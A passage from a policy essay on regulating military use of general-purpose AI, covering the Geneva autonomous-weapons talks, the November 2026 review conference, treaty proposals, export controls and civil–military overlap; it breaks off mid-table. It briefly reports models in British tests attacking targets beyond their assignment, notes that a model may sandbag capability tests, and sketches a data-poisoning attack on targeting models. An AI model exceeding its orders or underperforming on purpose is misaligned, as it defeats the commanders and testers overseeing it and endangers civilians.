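- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical;
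- limits on scale, types of target, time, space and number of engagements;
- assurance that only a person can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Delegations rewrote this part of the text before adopting it. The provision on mission parameters seems to have remained in the text until at least the final evening, when Türkiye said it understood the provision to allow autonomous functions within parameters a person authorised earlier.

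That provision would be especially useful for a general-purpose model working as an agent. Suppose a commander orders such a model to watch a road with armed drones, and its plan starts with destroying a radar that threatens the drones. The model has then added a target, which only a person may do under the provision. This could realistically happen, given how GPT-6 Astra behaved in the British tests. A model that exceeds its orders can also ignore this rule, so the army would need separate software to block the new target.

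The provisions apply only to weapons that meet the definition, so they do not give an officer who relies on a model's advice a minimum time to think or a right to see the original images.

### Testing, legal reviews and updates

The July draft also called for weapons that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Because in den Bosch thought it difficult to ensure that people actually understand a weapon, he softened a related paragraph on 3 September to require only that the weapon "can be understood". In his summary after the adoption, he said that people must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

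The change makes it easier for general-purpose models to qualify. Hardly any model would if commanders had to understand why it produced each output. If they need to understand only its likely effects, they might rely on test results together with hard limits on area and targets. A ship's crew can list the Phalanx gun's possible targets without reading its code, but a language model's targets are harder to predict because it may select a different building when someone rewords the question.

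The experts also debated how realistic tests should be. In the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), a transcript from 2 September, Mexico's delegate asks for simulations that reflect the unpredictability of real combat, partly because the software may be biased. Mexico prefers "realistic" but could accept "representative", the ICRC's suggestion. Either term would rule out testing a drone only in clear weather on an empty range, but they don't set a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of trials, so a state could describe its tests as representative after 300 trials or 30,000.

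Many delegations at that meeting wanted new legal reviews for modifications that might affect how a weapon chooses or attacks targets. This would improve on Article 36, which has no clause on updates. It was difficult to decide how large a change must be to require a review. Mexico and Belgium had concerns about the term "substantial", and in den Bosch replaced such wording with "material", which he considered clearer.

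Neither term fits a general-purpose model very well. A new radar on a drone is a visible change with a known function, but nobody can know whether the side effects of retraining a model are material without testing for them. A cautious state would treat every new version as a material change and repeat at least some of its tests, while a less cautious one might not retest until after an accident.

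Türkiye recorded that each state would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations. This matters most for countries outside Additional Protocol I, such as Türkiye and the United States. Türkiye also said that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. Without these, other governments would have little chance to check whether a software limit was real.

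Armenia would also have liked the text to cover the transfer of autonomous weapons to other users and the risk that they end up in the wrong hands.

### The case for existing law and the case for a treaty

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, and both prefer national guidelines to a binding treaty. Humanitarian law does apply to all weapons, including future ones, whatever software they use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. It considered human control important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

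If a machine made fewer mistakes than a tired soldier, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. But someone would have to demonstrate that with tests, and existing law doesn't require states to show their tests to anyone. Supporters of new rules also see a gap in accountability. In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, in den Bosch explained that humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals and none on machines. Others reply that the person who activates a weapon remains responsible. That principle works well for a missile with a known target, but less well for a model that chooses a target its operator could not have foreseen.

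China, by contrast, submitted a position paper to the Convention in 2018 that gave the weapons of concern five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of circumstances, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone with a working off switch would not fit this description, and a drone with a general-purpose model whose parameters stay fixed after delivery probably would not either. China could therefore support a ban on such weapons with almost no restriction on its own forces. Defenders of the approach could say that it singles out the worst weapons and that states may find a narrow ban easier to accept. At the preparatory meeting, China supported further rules within the Convention and a mandate acceptable to everyone.

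Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that China, Russia and the United States were among the states that wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the definition.

The ICRC, Stop Killer Robots and states such as Austria want a binding treaty soon. Austria argued in September that only work towards a definite outcome, not another round of discussion, would settle what the experts had left open. It also warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Such differences would also matter in practice, because two armies that define "material" differently will retest the same model at different times.

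### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met for five days in Geneva to decide what to do with the experts' text. Russia opposed the agenda from the start and objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union. Digi24's *ONU a convenit să elaboreze reguli pentru armele autonome letale*, which draws on several news agencies, reports that about 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, summed up the dispute by saying that some countries had the power and others had the majority. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiation", and the final decision uses "elaboration" instead.

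All 128 parties accepted the compromise in the early hours of 21 November. A group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. The Convention could end up with a binding protocol or only a voluntary document, and the parties have not yet agreed which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open", according to A News. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Both are right, because the new mandate goes further than the last one, which was limited to elements of an instrument, but a state that does not want a treaty can still take part for two years and then block it.

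The technology could also change a great deal in two years. If the length of task that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold by late 2028. A treaty would then still need ratification, and the protocol on blinding lasers, a much simpler ban, took almost three years to enter into force.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, as others did for the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. No single opponent could block it, and it might influence even states that stayed out. However, the United States, Russia and China have not joined the mines or cluster munitions treaties, and in 2025 five European states, worried about Russia, decided to leave the one on mines. If the main military powers also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind the armed forces most likely to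 put a general-purpose model in a weapon.

### How many states want a treaty

Campaigners and officials cite several numbers, which measure different things.

| Number of states | When | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 120 | May 2025 | Support for calls to negotiate a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch |
| More than 70 | August 2026 | Readiness to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text |
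| 163 | October 2026 | Votes for a General Assembly committee's resolution, according to the ICRC |
| 98 | November 2026 | Support for a legally binding instrument during the Review Conference |

The figure of 98 comes from the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This is the campaign's own count, but it is close to the news agencies' estimate of about 100. It may include some states that are not parties to the Convention, as the August count did. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) found more than 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them parties to the Convention.

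The figure of 163 is from a vote in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where all 193 UN members can take part. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate "an instrument", which need not be binding. The number comes from an organisation that wants a treaty, but it is in line with earlier votes. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The following year, 156 states backed a resolution that called for completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

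The 2024 vote also shows why such a number is a poor measure of support for a treaty. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no, although Human Rights Watch lists the United States, India and Israel among the states that have blocked negotiations. A government can vote for more talks in New York and still refuse binding rules in Geneva. The best estimate of support for a binding instrument is therefore about 100 states.

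### Talks on military AI beyond weapons

Other talks cover military AI as a whole, including models that only advise. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. The Seoul summit produced the Blueprint for Action, and the February 2026 summit in Spain produced a declaration that the United States and China did not sign. Reuters reported that the signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing.

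These commitments would apply to an officer's targeting assistant as well as to a drone, which makes REAIM broader than the Convention. They are voluntary and impose no further duties when a model's abilities or use change. The drop from about 60 endorsements in Seoul to 35 in Spain suggests that governments are becoming more reluctant to accept even voluntary limits, although the two documents differ.

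The General Assembly began separate work on military AI in December 2024 with a resolution that asked governments for their views. Another resolution in 2025 provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, which are for sharing views, not writing rules. This work does not exclude any kind of model, but it is at a much earlier stage than the talks on weapons.

In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a paper for the UN's disarmament office, Unal and Richard (2024) suggest that governments could require companies, by contract, to review the legality of their products in addition to the state's own review. Governments could do this without waiting for a treaty. The maker of a single-purpose missile could carry out such a review fairly easily, but the developer of a general-purpose model could do so only if the armed force told it how it planned to use the model and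 informed it when it wanted to use the model for something else.

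## Researchers' proposals for restriction and staged regulation

Two position papers by AI researchers call for shared tests, more openness about military AI, and bans on a few uses. Other proposals start with restrictions, either a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or an agreement on uses of AI that no state may allow. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because a pause on superintelligence would mainly restrict the training of future models and would not stop an armed force from connecting a current model to a launcher.

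### A definition that includes advisers

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that modern AI has created a class of weapon that existing rules do not fit. They call it "AI-LAWS", short for AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems. A system belongs to the class if it meets both of these criteria:

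- It cannot work without machine learning, and the machine learning brings risks of its own, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings.
- At least one capability that depends on machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with some autonomy. Human oversight does not exempt it.

The name is misleading because the word "advice" extends the definition to software that does not attack anything. The paper's examples include Lavender, Maven and ChatBIT alongside armed drones. The definition's main strength is that it would cover a general-purpose model that ranks vehicles for an officer, which falls outside the Geneva experts' definition and does not need the Pentagon's senior review.

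Older autonomous weapons would not count. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals, follows a simple tracking rule, so its behaviour is predictable. A neural network can fail in less obvious ways. If engineers train a targeting model on pictures from many climates but adjust it until it passes tests run only in Europe, it may fit European conditions so closely that it does badly in the tropics, even though its training covered them. Performance can also drift after deployment, for example because the enemy changes its camouflage.

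The definition is too broad. It puts a small image classifier on a drone in the same class as a general-purpose model at headquarters, although testers can list every possible output of the classifier but not of the model. The definition also leaves unclear what counts as advice about lethal force. For example, a summary of patrol reports becomes such advice only when a commander uses it to pick a target.

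### Five policies for military AI

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ban AI from nuclear launch decisions, even with a person overseeing it. They would also ban or tightly constrain AI advice on nuclear strategy. Their proposal goes much further than Biden and Xi's statement in Lima, which did not address such advice.

Their central proposal is a voluntary international consortium that sets standards for testing. These would include benchmarks for behaviour, minimum performance in changed conditions, and records of known failures. Real-world performance would count for more than whether anyone can explain the model's reasoning. Each government would test its own weapons with its own staff, so it would not have to reveal secrets. Members would keep revising the standards, as engineers do with internet protocols. A fixed treaty would make such revision difficult.

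A consortium could handle model updates better than the Geneva text does, because its members could decide which changes require new tests and revise that list as they learn. But it would bind only the states that joined. The paper also suggests that the consortium could coordinate audits and verify compliance, but this would be hard if governments did all their own testing in private, because an outside auditor who saw only a certificate would have to trust the government that issued it.

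Another ban would cover "AI generals", systems that issue battlefield commands to human soldiers. People tend to trust fluent machines too much, and a soldier under fire has little chance to question an order. The ban would not affect the Pentagon's orchestrator, which passes a person's orders to drones. The ban would be easy to evade if an officer could forward a model's orders with one click, since the officer would then formally be giving them. To prevent that, the rule would need to require that the officer has enough time and information to change the orders.

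The remaining two proposals would mainly protect researchers. Under the first, states would clarify when civilian data centres, models and the people who work on them become lawful military targets. Under the second, universities and companies would publish their own rules on military work, disclose military funding and let students and junior staff choose whether to take part. Both address a real problem, but they would do little to protect people whose vehicles a drone mistakes for military ones.

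Britain has already moved towards the paper's approach. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, Britain's 2024 guidance proposes certification, outside audits and a ban on delegating some decisions to machines. The guidance is not binding and does not specify how to test a model that changes.

### The nuclear analogy and confidence-building measures

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, uses nuclear arms control as a guide. During the Cold War, both superpowers kept building weapons that made a crisis more dangerous, but eventually agreed to limit or remove some of them. They agreed while still adversaries because each was better off if both held back.

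Fujimoto and Benz argue that a government might want its enemy to keep people in charge of weapons, because a machine that pursues military objectives without compassion could be worse. Rivals would then share an interest in human control even if they don't trust each other. However, a government may still want to use fast machines itself while its enemy waits for human approval.

The analogy is weakest on verification. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, but no instrument can show that a model will not escalate. Fujimoto and Benz also accept other differences: private companies lead AI development, software needs less infrastructure than warheads, and models improve faster than diplomats can negotiate. Nuclear arms control has itself weakened, since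 New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

They concede that the time for AI arms control "may not be now" and point to confidence-building measures as another tool. These reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits on weapons. Cold War examples include the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 and advance notice of missile tests. For military AI, two governments might warn each other before an exercise with armed drones near a border, describe how they test their models, or agree how to report an accident.

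Suppose a drone patrolling a border mistakes a warning shot for an attack and fires back. Governments have usually defused such incidents by producing evidence of what went wrong. If the drone uses a general-purpose model, its owner may be unable to explain why it fired or promise that it will not happen again. Fujimoto and Benz therefore want communication procedures in place before deployment. A hotline would help only if the caller could give a credible account of what happened, so both sides would also need to record the model's inputs and outputs.

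Confidence-building measures are probably the easiest safeguard to start with. They can cover any model without anyone having to define AGI or autonomy, because an exercise or accident triggers them. But they bind only governments that choose to take part, and they don't ensure that a weapon is reliable, since a government can give full notice of a drone exercise and still field a drone that cannot tell a bus from a truck.

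### Proposals to restrict first

The best-known moratorium proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports developing it. The nonprofit launched the statement on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The statement had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026.

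The statement doesn't specify how either condition would be measured or who would judge it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes the institute's own poll, in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. If 64% later supported building it, governments could disagree about whether that was strong buy-in. The definition of superintelligence also varies. The statement describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most", a level that a model could reach much sooner. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That description is fair only if someone can eventually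 certify that the conditions have been met, because otherwise the prohibition could not end.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which civil society groups launched at the UN in September 2025, asks governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. A weapons agreement under the Convention will almost certainly miss that deadline because of the two-year mandate from November. The call endorses no specific red line, but its examples include giving AI authority over nuclear launches and using lethal autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control and clear human accountability". The UN and the Red Cross have a more direct proposal for weapons, a joint call for bans and restrictions that they renewed in August 2026, according to Keaten (2026), in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

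*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It would prohibit training new models with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban training another like it. It would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

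| Proposal | What it would forbid | Until when | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's statement | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public buy-in | Nobody named |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Uses and behaviours that states have yet to choose | No end date | States would agree the lines; national regulators and an international body could check compliance |
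| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations and research towards superintelligence | No end date; possible conditions include years of success in making AI follow human intentions | A council that starts with the United States and China and amends the treaty by consensus |

None of these three singles out AGI in weapons. An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would ban the development of AGI, which would also keep it out of weapons. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) contains the most direct proposal for general-purpose models, a single line in a list of possible measures: "Outlawing military and police use of general-purpose AI models". That would end the use of GenAI.mil for memos as well as any use in targeting, and the line includes no condition for lifting the ban.

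The halt to development in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues might do little to limit the use of AI in combat systems. People could keep using existing models, and an armed force could still put one in charge of a drone. But the halt would give testers time to catch up, because the models they were testing would not be obsolete within months.

### From disclosure to prohibition

Under progressive regulation, an armed force at first only has to disclose that it is using a model, and the rules tighten when evidence of danger appears. A restrictive policy initially bans the use and loosens when evidence of safety appears. The two approaches differ most when there is little evidence either way, as is usual with a new model.

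The sequence below is an illustration and not any researcher's proposal.

| Stage | What triggers it | What the armed force must do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A headquarters that plans attacks starts using a general-purpose model | Report the model, its version and its job to the legislature |
| Independent testing | The model starts to recommend targets | Have outside testers try it in realistic conditions, and again after each update |
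| Limits on use | The model's output can reach a weapon's controls | Fix the area, target types and duration in separate software, and have a person approve each target |
| Prohibition | The model exceeds its orders in more than 1% of test runs | Keep that version out of weapons |

Confidence-building measures belong at the disclosure stage, and the proposed consortium could write the tests. Red lines belong in the last row of the table, as does the paper's proposed ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions, although that ban would apply regardless of a model's score. The Statement on Superintelligence is stricter than anything in the table because it would stop developers from building the system.

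In the British tests, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol both attacked targets outside their assignment in well over 1% of simulated runs. If a weapons test gave similar results, the rule in the last row would already exclude both models. The British tests involved hacking with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the figures for drones might be very different and would have to be measured.

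### Triggers and how they fail

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest trigger to count, but the count becomes misleading as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today could be matched in four years with about 1/81 as many, or 1.2 × 10²². This is barely above the level at which their proposed monitoring would begin, which is why they also want to restrict research.

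Fujimoto and Benz suspect that compute predicts risk better in military AI than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test this. Russia's V2U drone gives reason for doubt. If Ukraine's account is right, the drone selects targets with a small commercial computer, and its image-recognition software would probably fall far below any compute limit meant for superintelligence.

A capability test comes closer to what matters. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) suggests that rules for AGI should name capabilities that could lead to it, because those are easier to define than generality. But scores depend on the set-up. Astra, for example, would have met an 80% threshold on the game-like test ARC-AGI-3 with one set of supporting software but not with the other. A model may also deliberately do badly, and a developer with a contract at stake has little reason to look hard for the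 best score.

For weapons, a model's use is a better trigger for regulation than its capability, because connecting a model to a launcher is observable and the rule applies however capable the model is. A rule based on use fails when people use a tool for something new without changing any equipment. For example, officers who are supposed to read a model's summaries may begin asking it which building to hit first. Logs of their requests could reveal this if someone outside the headquarters reads them.

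Accidents provide evidence from real operations, but only after someone has been hurt. The armed force often controls that evidence, and it may be impossible to tell whether the model, the sensor or the officer caused a bad strike. Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, but dates don't reflect what models can do, as with the deadlines in Section 1535, so they work better for ending permissions than for starting safeguards.

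The arrival of AGI is the worst trigger for restrictions because there is no agreed test for it. A government that wanted to keep using a model could deny that the model was AGI.

### The case for an interim step

A temporary ban makes sense if mistakes are hard to undo. Anyone who has a copy of a trained model can keep running it. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should therefore halt development before anyone trains a dangerous model, since afterwards they would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Acting early also helps because commanders who have not yet handed a task to a machine still have the staff to do it. However, a ban blocks good uses along with bad ones, such as a model that would save lives by recognising wounded soldiers better than a tired operator does.

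Staged rules can start while states still disagree about the final ones. The United States made this argument about autonomous weapons in 2023, when a spokesman said that states wanting a treaty should support the non-binding proposal of Washington and its allies "even if they only do so as an intermediate step" (Breaking Defense, 2023). More than three years later, the experts have agreed a non-binding text, and the United States still opposes binding rules. This is a good reason to ask for a date for the next step, though it doesn't prove that the offer was insincere.

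Many researchers combine the two approaches. Chang, in *Taming the Terminator*, favours targeted prohibitions and non-binding measures because broad international regulation faces large political obstacles. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) separates what governments must prohibit, mainly runaway progress to superintelligence, from the powerful general-purpose AI they must manage. Even Scher and colleagues would build up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. An immediate ban suits AI control of nuclear launch, because states can define this use without measuring capability and would give up little. Staged rules are better suited to AI target recommendations, because the danger depends on the model, the weapon and the time an officer has to check each recommendation.

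### Secret violations, slow rules and permanent exceptions

States can break bans in secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a vast hidden weapons programme. Fujimoto and Benz expect compliance to be even harder to verify for military AI than for biology, because software is intangible and civilian and military uses look alike. Inspections can help. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an inspection body, has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. That total does not include any stockpiles that states hid.

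A ban can still be useful if a state secretly violates it, because a state that hides a weapon cannot easily train thousands of soldiers to use it or sell it abroad. Secret violations are most dangerous when a small hidden advantage could decide a war, and Weisiger and Fearon doubt that AGI would provide such an advantage. Enforcement also carries risks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort, so a false accusation could start the kind of conflict that safeguards are supposed to prevent.

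Staged rules have more trouble keeping up. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year, so a consortium that revised its tests annually would be testing for last year's failures. Meeting more often would help only if members could agree quickly, and a state with a new weapon has a reason to delay. A better remedy is to make approval lapse automatically when the model or its use changes. The new version would then stay out of the weapon until reviewers approved it, which would give the armed force a reason to pay for faster testing and, in an urgent war, to ask for a waiver.

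Temporary permission can also become permanent. An army that gets two years to use a model for target recommendations will train officers on it, move analysts to other jobs and sign contracts for upgrades. By the time the permission expires, ending it may look more dangerous than renewing it. An expiry date works only if the army keeps enough analysts to work without the model and practises doing so.

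Temporary bans can also become hard to lift. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, fundamental changes need consensus in the council, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place even after most scientists thought them unnecessary. A country that was behind in AI might do so simply to stop its rival from pulling further ahead.

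## Why civilian and military AI are hard to govern separately

Bans and staged rules both depend on somebody noticing when a civilian model becomes part of a weapon. This is hard because the model may not change. An army can take the model a software company uses and give it a different prompt, a different source of data or a few hours of extra training. Governments have fairly good control over the chips that large models need, but almost none over published models. They also see very little of what a rival's armed forces do with the chips or the models.

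### One set of parameters, two uses

A delivery company could ask a model to plan routes for 40 vans so that they reach 200 addresses by six o'clock and avoid a closed bridge. An air force could ask the same model to send 40 drones to 200 targets by dawn and avoid the enemy's radar. In both cases, the model matches vehicles to places under constraints using the same parameters, and the military purpose appears only in the prompt.

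A system may also be military because of the data fed into it. A model that describes pictures from a warehouse camera will describe video from a drone if an engineer connects it to one. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, give the example of crop-monitoring drones, which could scout a battlefield or attack after small adjustments. If a model doesn't know an army's abbreviations or report formats, the army can fine-tune it by training it a little further on specialised examples.

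Copying a model costs almost nothing. Even a 200-gigabyte model fits on a portable drive and transfers in less than half an hour over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Nuclear material is much easier to track than AI models. To check a plant, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) take its opening stock, add what it received, and subtract what it shipped and what is left. If several kilograms are missing, they investigate, because the agency cannot rule out a bomb once someone has about eight kilograms of plutonium. This method would not detect the theft of a model, since a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Plutonium also comes from reactors and processing plants that are hard to hide. Training a large model also requires a large facility, a building full of chips, so the comparison with nuclear material works better for making models than for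 using them.

### Open-weight models

ChatBIT, the Chinese military question-answering tool that Reuters described in November 2024, shows how little training it can take to adapt a civilian model for military use. The researchers trained an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 additional records of military dialogue. If the records averaged 500 word-pieces each, they totaled 50 million, compared with at least a trillion in Meta's original training. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter per word-piece, the extra training would have taken about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a single modern AI chip could do in roughly three hours. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring only above 10²² operations, about 2,500 times as many.

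Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to stop people who had already downloaded the model. Within days of the Reuters report, the company opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors. ChatBIT is evidence that a licence will not keep a published model away from a foreign army. It is only weak evidence of danger, because it answered questions, used a model that was already old and may never have reached Chinese troops.

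In May 2026 the Pentagon also turned to open-weight models. Its agreements with Nvidia and the start-up Reflection show that it wants such models on classified networks alongside closed ones, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, had argued that open models often suit national security better because users can fully understand and easily adapt them.

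Huang was right that armed forces can adapt open-weight models. They can retrain a model, test it for as long as they like and keep the same version for years, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. That would have avoided much of the dispute over Claude. But he overstated how well anyone understands these models. Engineers can inspect every published parameter without learning why the model labels a bus as a truck. An enemy can also download the parameters and test millions of inputs, unnoticed, to find ones that fool the model.

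### Where civilian rules stop

The EU AI Act, the most extensive AI law in force, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A model built only for an army is therefore outside the act, but a developer that also sells its model to civilians in the EU must document it. For the most powerful models, the developer must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. Even then, the act does not cover the army's use of the model, so it does not require anyone to test whether the model can tell a bus from a truck in drone video.

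The EU excluded military AI from the act because its treaties leave national security to the member states and because, according to the act's preamble, international law is the more suitable framework for regulating lethal force. But international law does not yet contain specific rules for general-purpose AI models. Article 36 leaves weapons reviews to each state, and the Geneva experts' text is not binding.

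Civilian safety research has a similar gap. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a joint work by Chinese and foreign experts, calls military uses an important part of AI safety but does not examine them. This is understandable, since armed forces publish little about their AI. It also stresses that a model's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings, all of which change when an army connects the model to a drone. A good civilian safety record is therefore weak evidence that a model is fit for a combat system.

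### Controls from the chip to the weapon

Chips are the most promising point of control because they are physical and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The United States already required licences to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). On 19 November 2026 it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

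Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own. He thinks China is "probably many years behind", though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Smuggling and Chinese-made chips are the main ways around US export controls. New controls also don't affect chips already in China.

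Renting chips was another way around the controls. A Chinese company could use chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, without importing any. The US Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules didn't cover selling computing capacity as a service, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Since 19 November a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

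A rough calculation suggests that this threshold would slow down a company trying to train the newest and largest models but, even with perfect enforcement, would have little effect on the military use of a model that already exists. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would need about five months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A 200-gigabyte model fits into the memory of three or four H100s, and a military headquarters might need only a few copies.

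The data-centre rule has other weak points. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media. These can run on the same chips as language models, so a data-centre operator has to know what a customer is running as well as who the customer is. The Commerce Department had also urged Congress to pass a bill giving it authority over remote access. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the department thought it needed a new law, and a company could make that argument in court.

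Model weights have less protection from export law. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The government never enforced it, and the November rule formally rescinds it, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms. That probably leaves no US export control specifically on weights. Nobody can recall published weights. Companies guard unpublished ones as trade secrets, but an employee or a hacker could steal them, and a rival can imitate a closed model by training another on its answers.

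A supplier can control how an army uses its AI only while the army needs that particular supplier, as the dispute over Claude showed. To Vima reports that many of the companies in the May agreements have said their tools will not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that companies must trust the military to use AI responsibly.

The final use matters most, and Directive 3000.09 and Article 36 reviews apply at this point, whichever chips or model a weapon contains. US export rules also restrict sales to Chinese military users, but a university or a private company can buy the chips, fine-tune the model and give the army the result. Usually only an army itself can see whether it follows its own rules on final use.

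### Separate models for targeting

Training data is harder to control than chips because much of it comes from the open internet and many companies already hold copies. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that this is already a military problem. They think the debate about dual-use AI has focused on hypothetical cases, such as a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon, and neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where armed forces already use AI and mistakes can kill civilians.

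The first argument is that commercial models learn from personal information such as names, photographs and posts, and no method reliably prevents an enemy from using this information to find people. For example, a model might help match a face in drone video to a soldier's name and home town because his family once posted a picture of him.

They also argue that a commercial model gives attackers more ways into a military system. Somebody could publish thousands of web pages that associate a certain paint pattern with ambulances, years before an army installs a model trained on those pages. The enemy could then paint its ammunition trucks the same way. It could also test patterns on the public version of the model until one worked.

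Khlaaf and West conclude that it may be necessary to "insulate" military AI and personal data from commercial foundation (general-purpose) models. For military systems, the case for insulation is stronger as a defense against attacks than as a way to protect personal data. An army that trained its own targeting software on data it had checked would be better protected against poisoned web pages. But insulating its own systems would not stop an enemy from using public models to look for its soldiers. To prevent that, developers would have to remove personal data before training, which they can no longer do for models they have already published.

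Insulation would also be expensive, because a separate model needs its own data and training. Such a model would probably also have less of the world knowledge that is the main thing Boulanin hopes a general-purpose model could add to a weapon. An army could reasonably use commercial models for memos and separately trained, narrower software to pick targets. Uses between these two are harder to separate, such as when a commercial model summarises the reports officers use to choose what to strike.

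The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and West work, argues more broadly for a moratorium on military uses of AI until there is rigorous evidence that they are safe. It points out that standard export and safety controls are hard to apply when the commercial and military models are not separate. Requiring armed forces to prove safety first is reasonable when a model picks targets, but excessive when it formats memos. The institute's main examples are Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which are not known to be general-purpose models, so they are better evidence about how armies use automated targeting than about the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

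### What rivals could verify

A government that kept civilian and military AI apart would want to know whether its rivals were doing the same. How much it could find out would depend on what exactly those rivals had promised to do.

| Promise | What a rival could check | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
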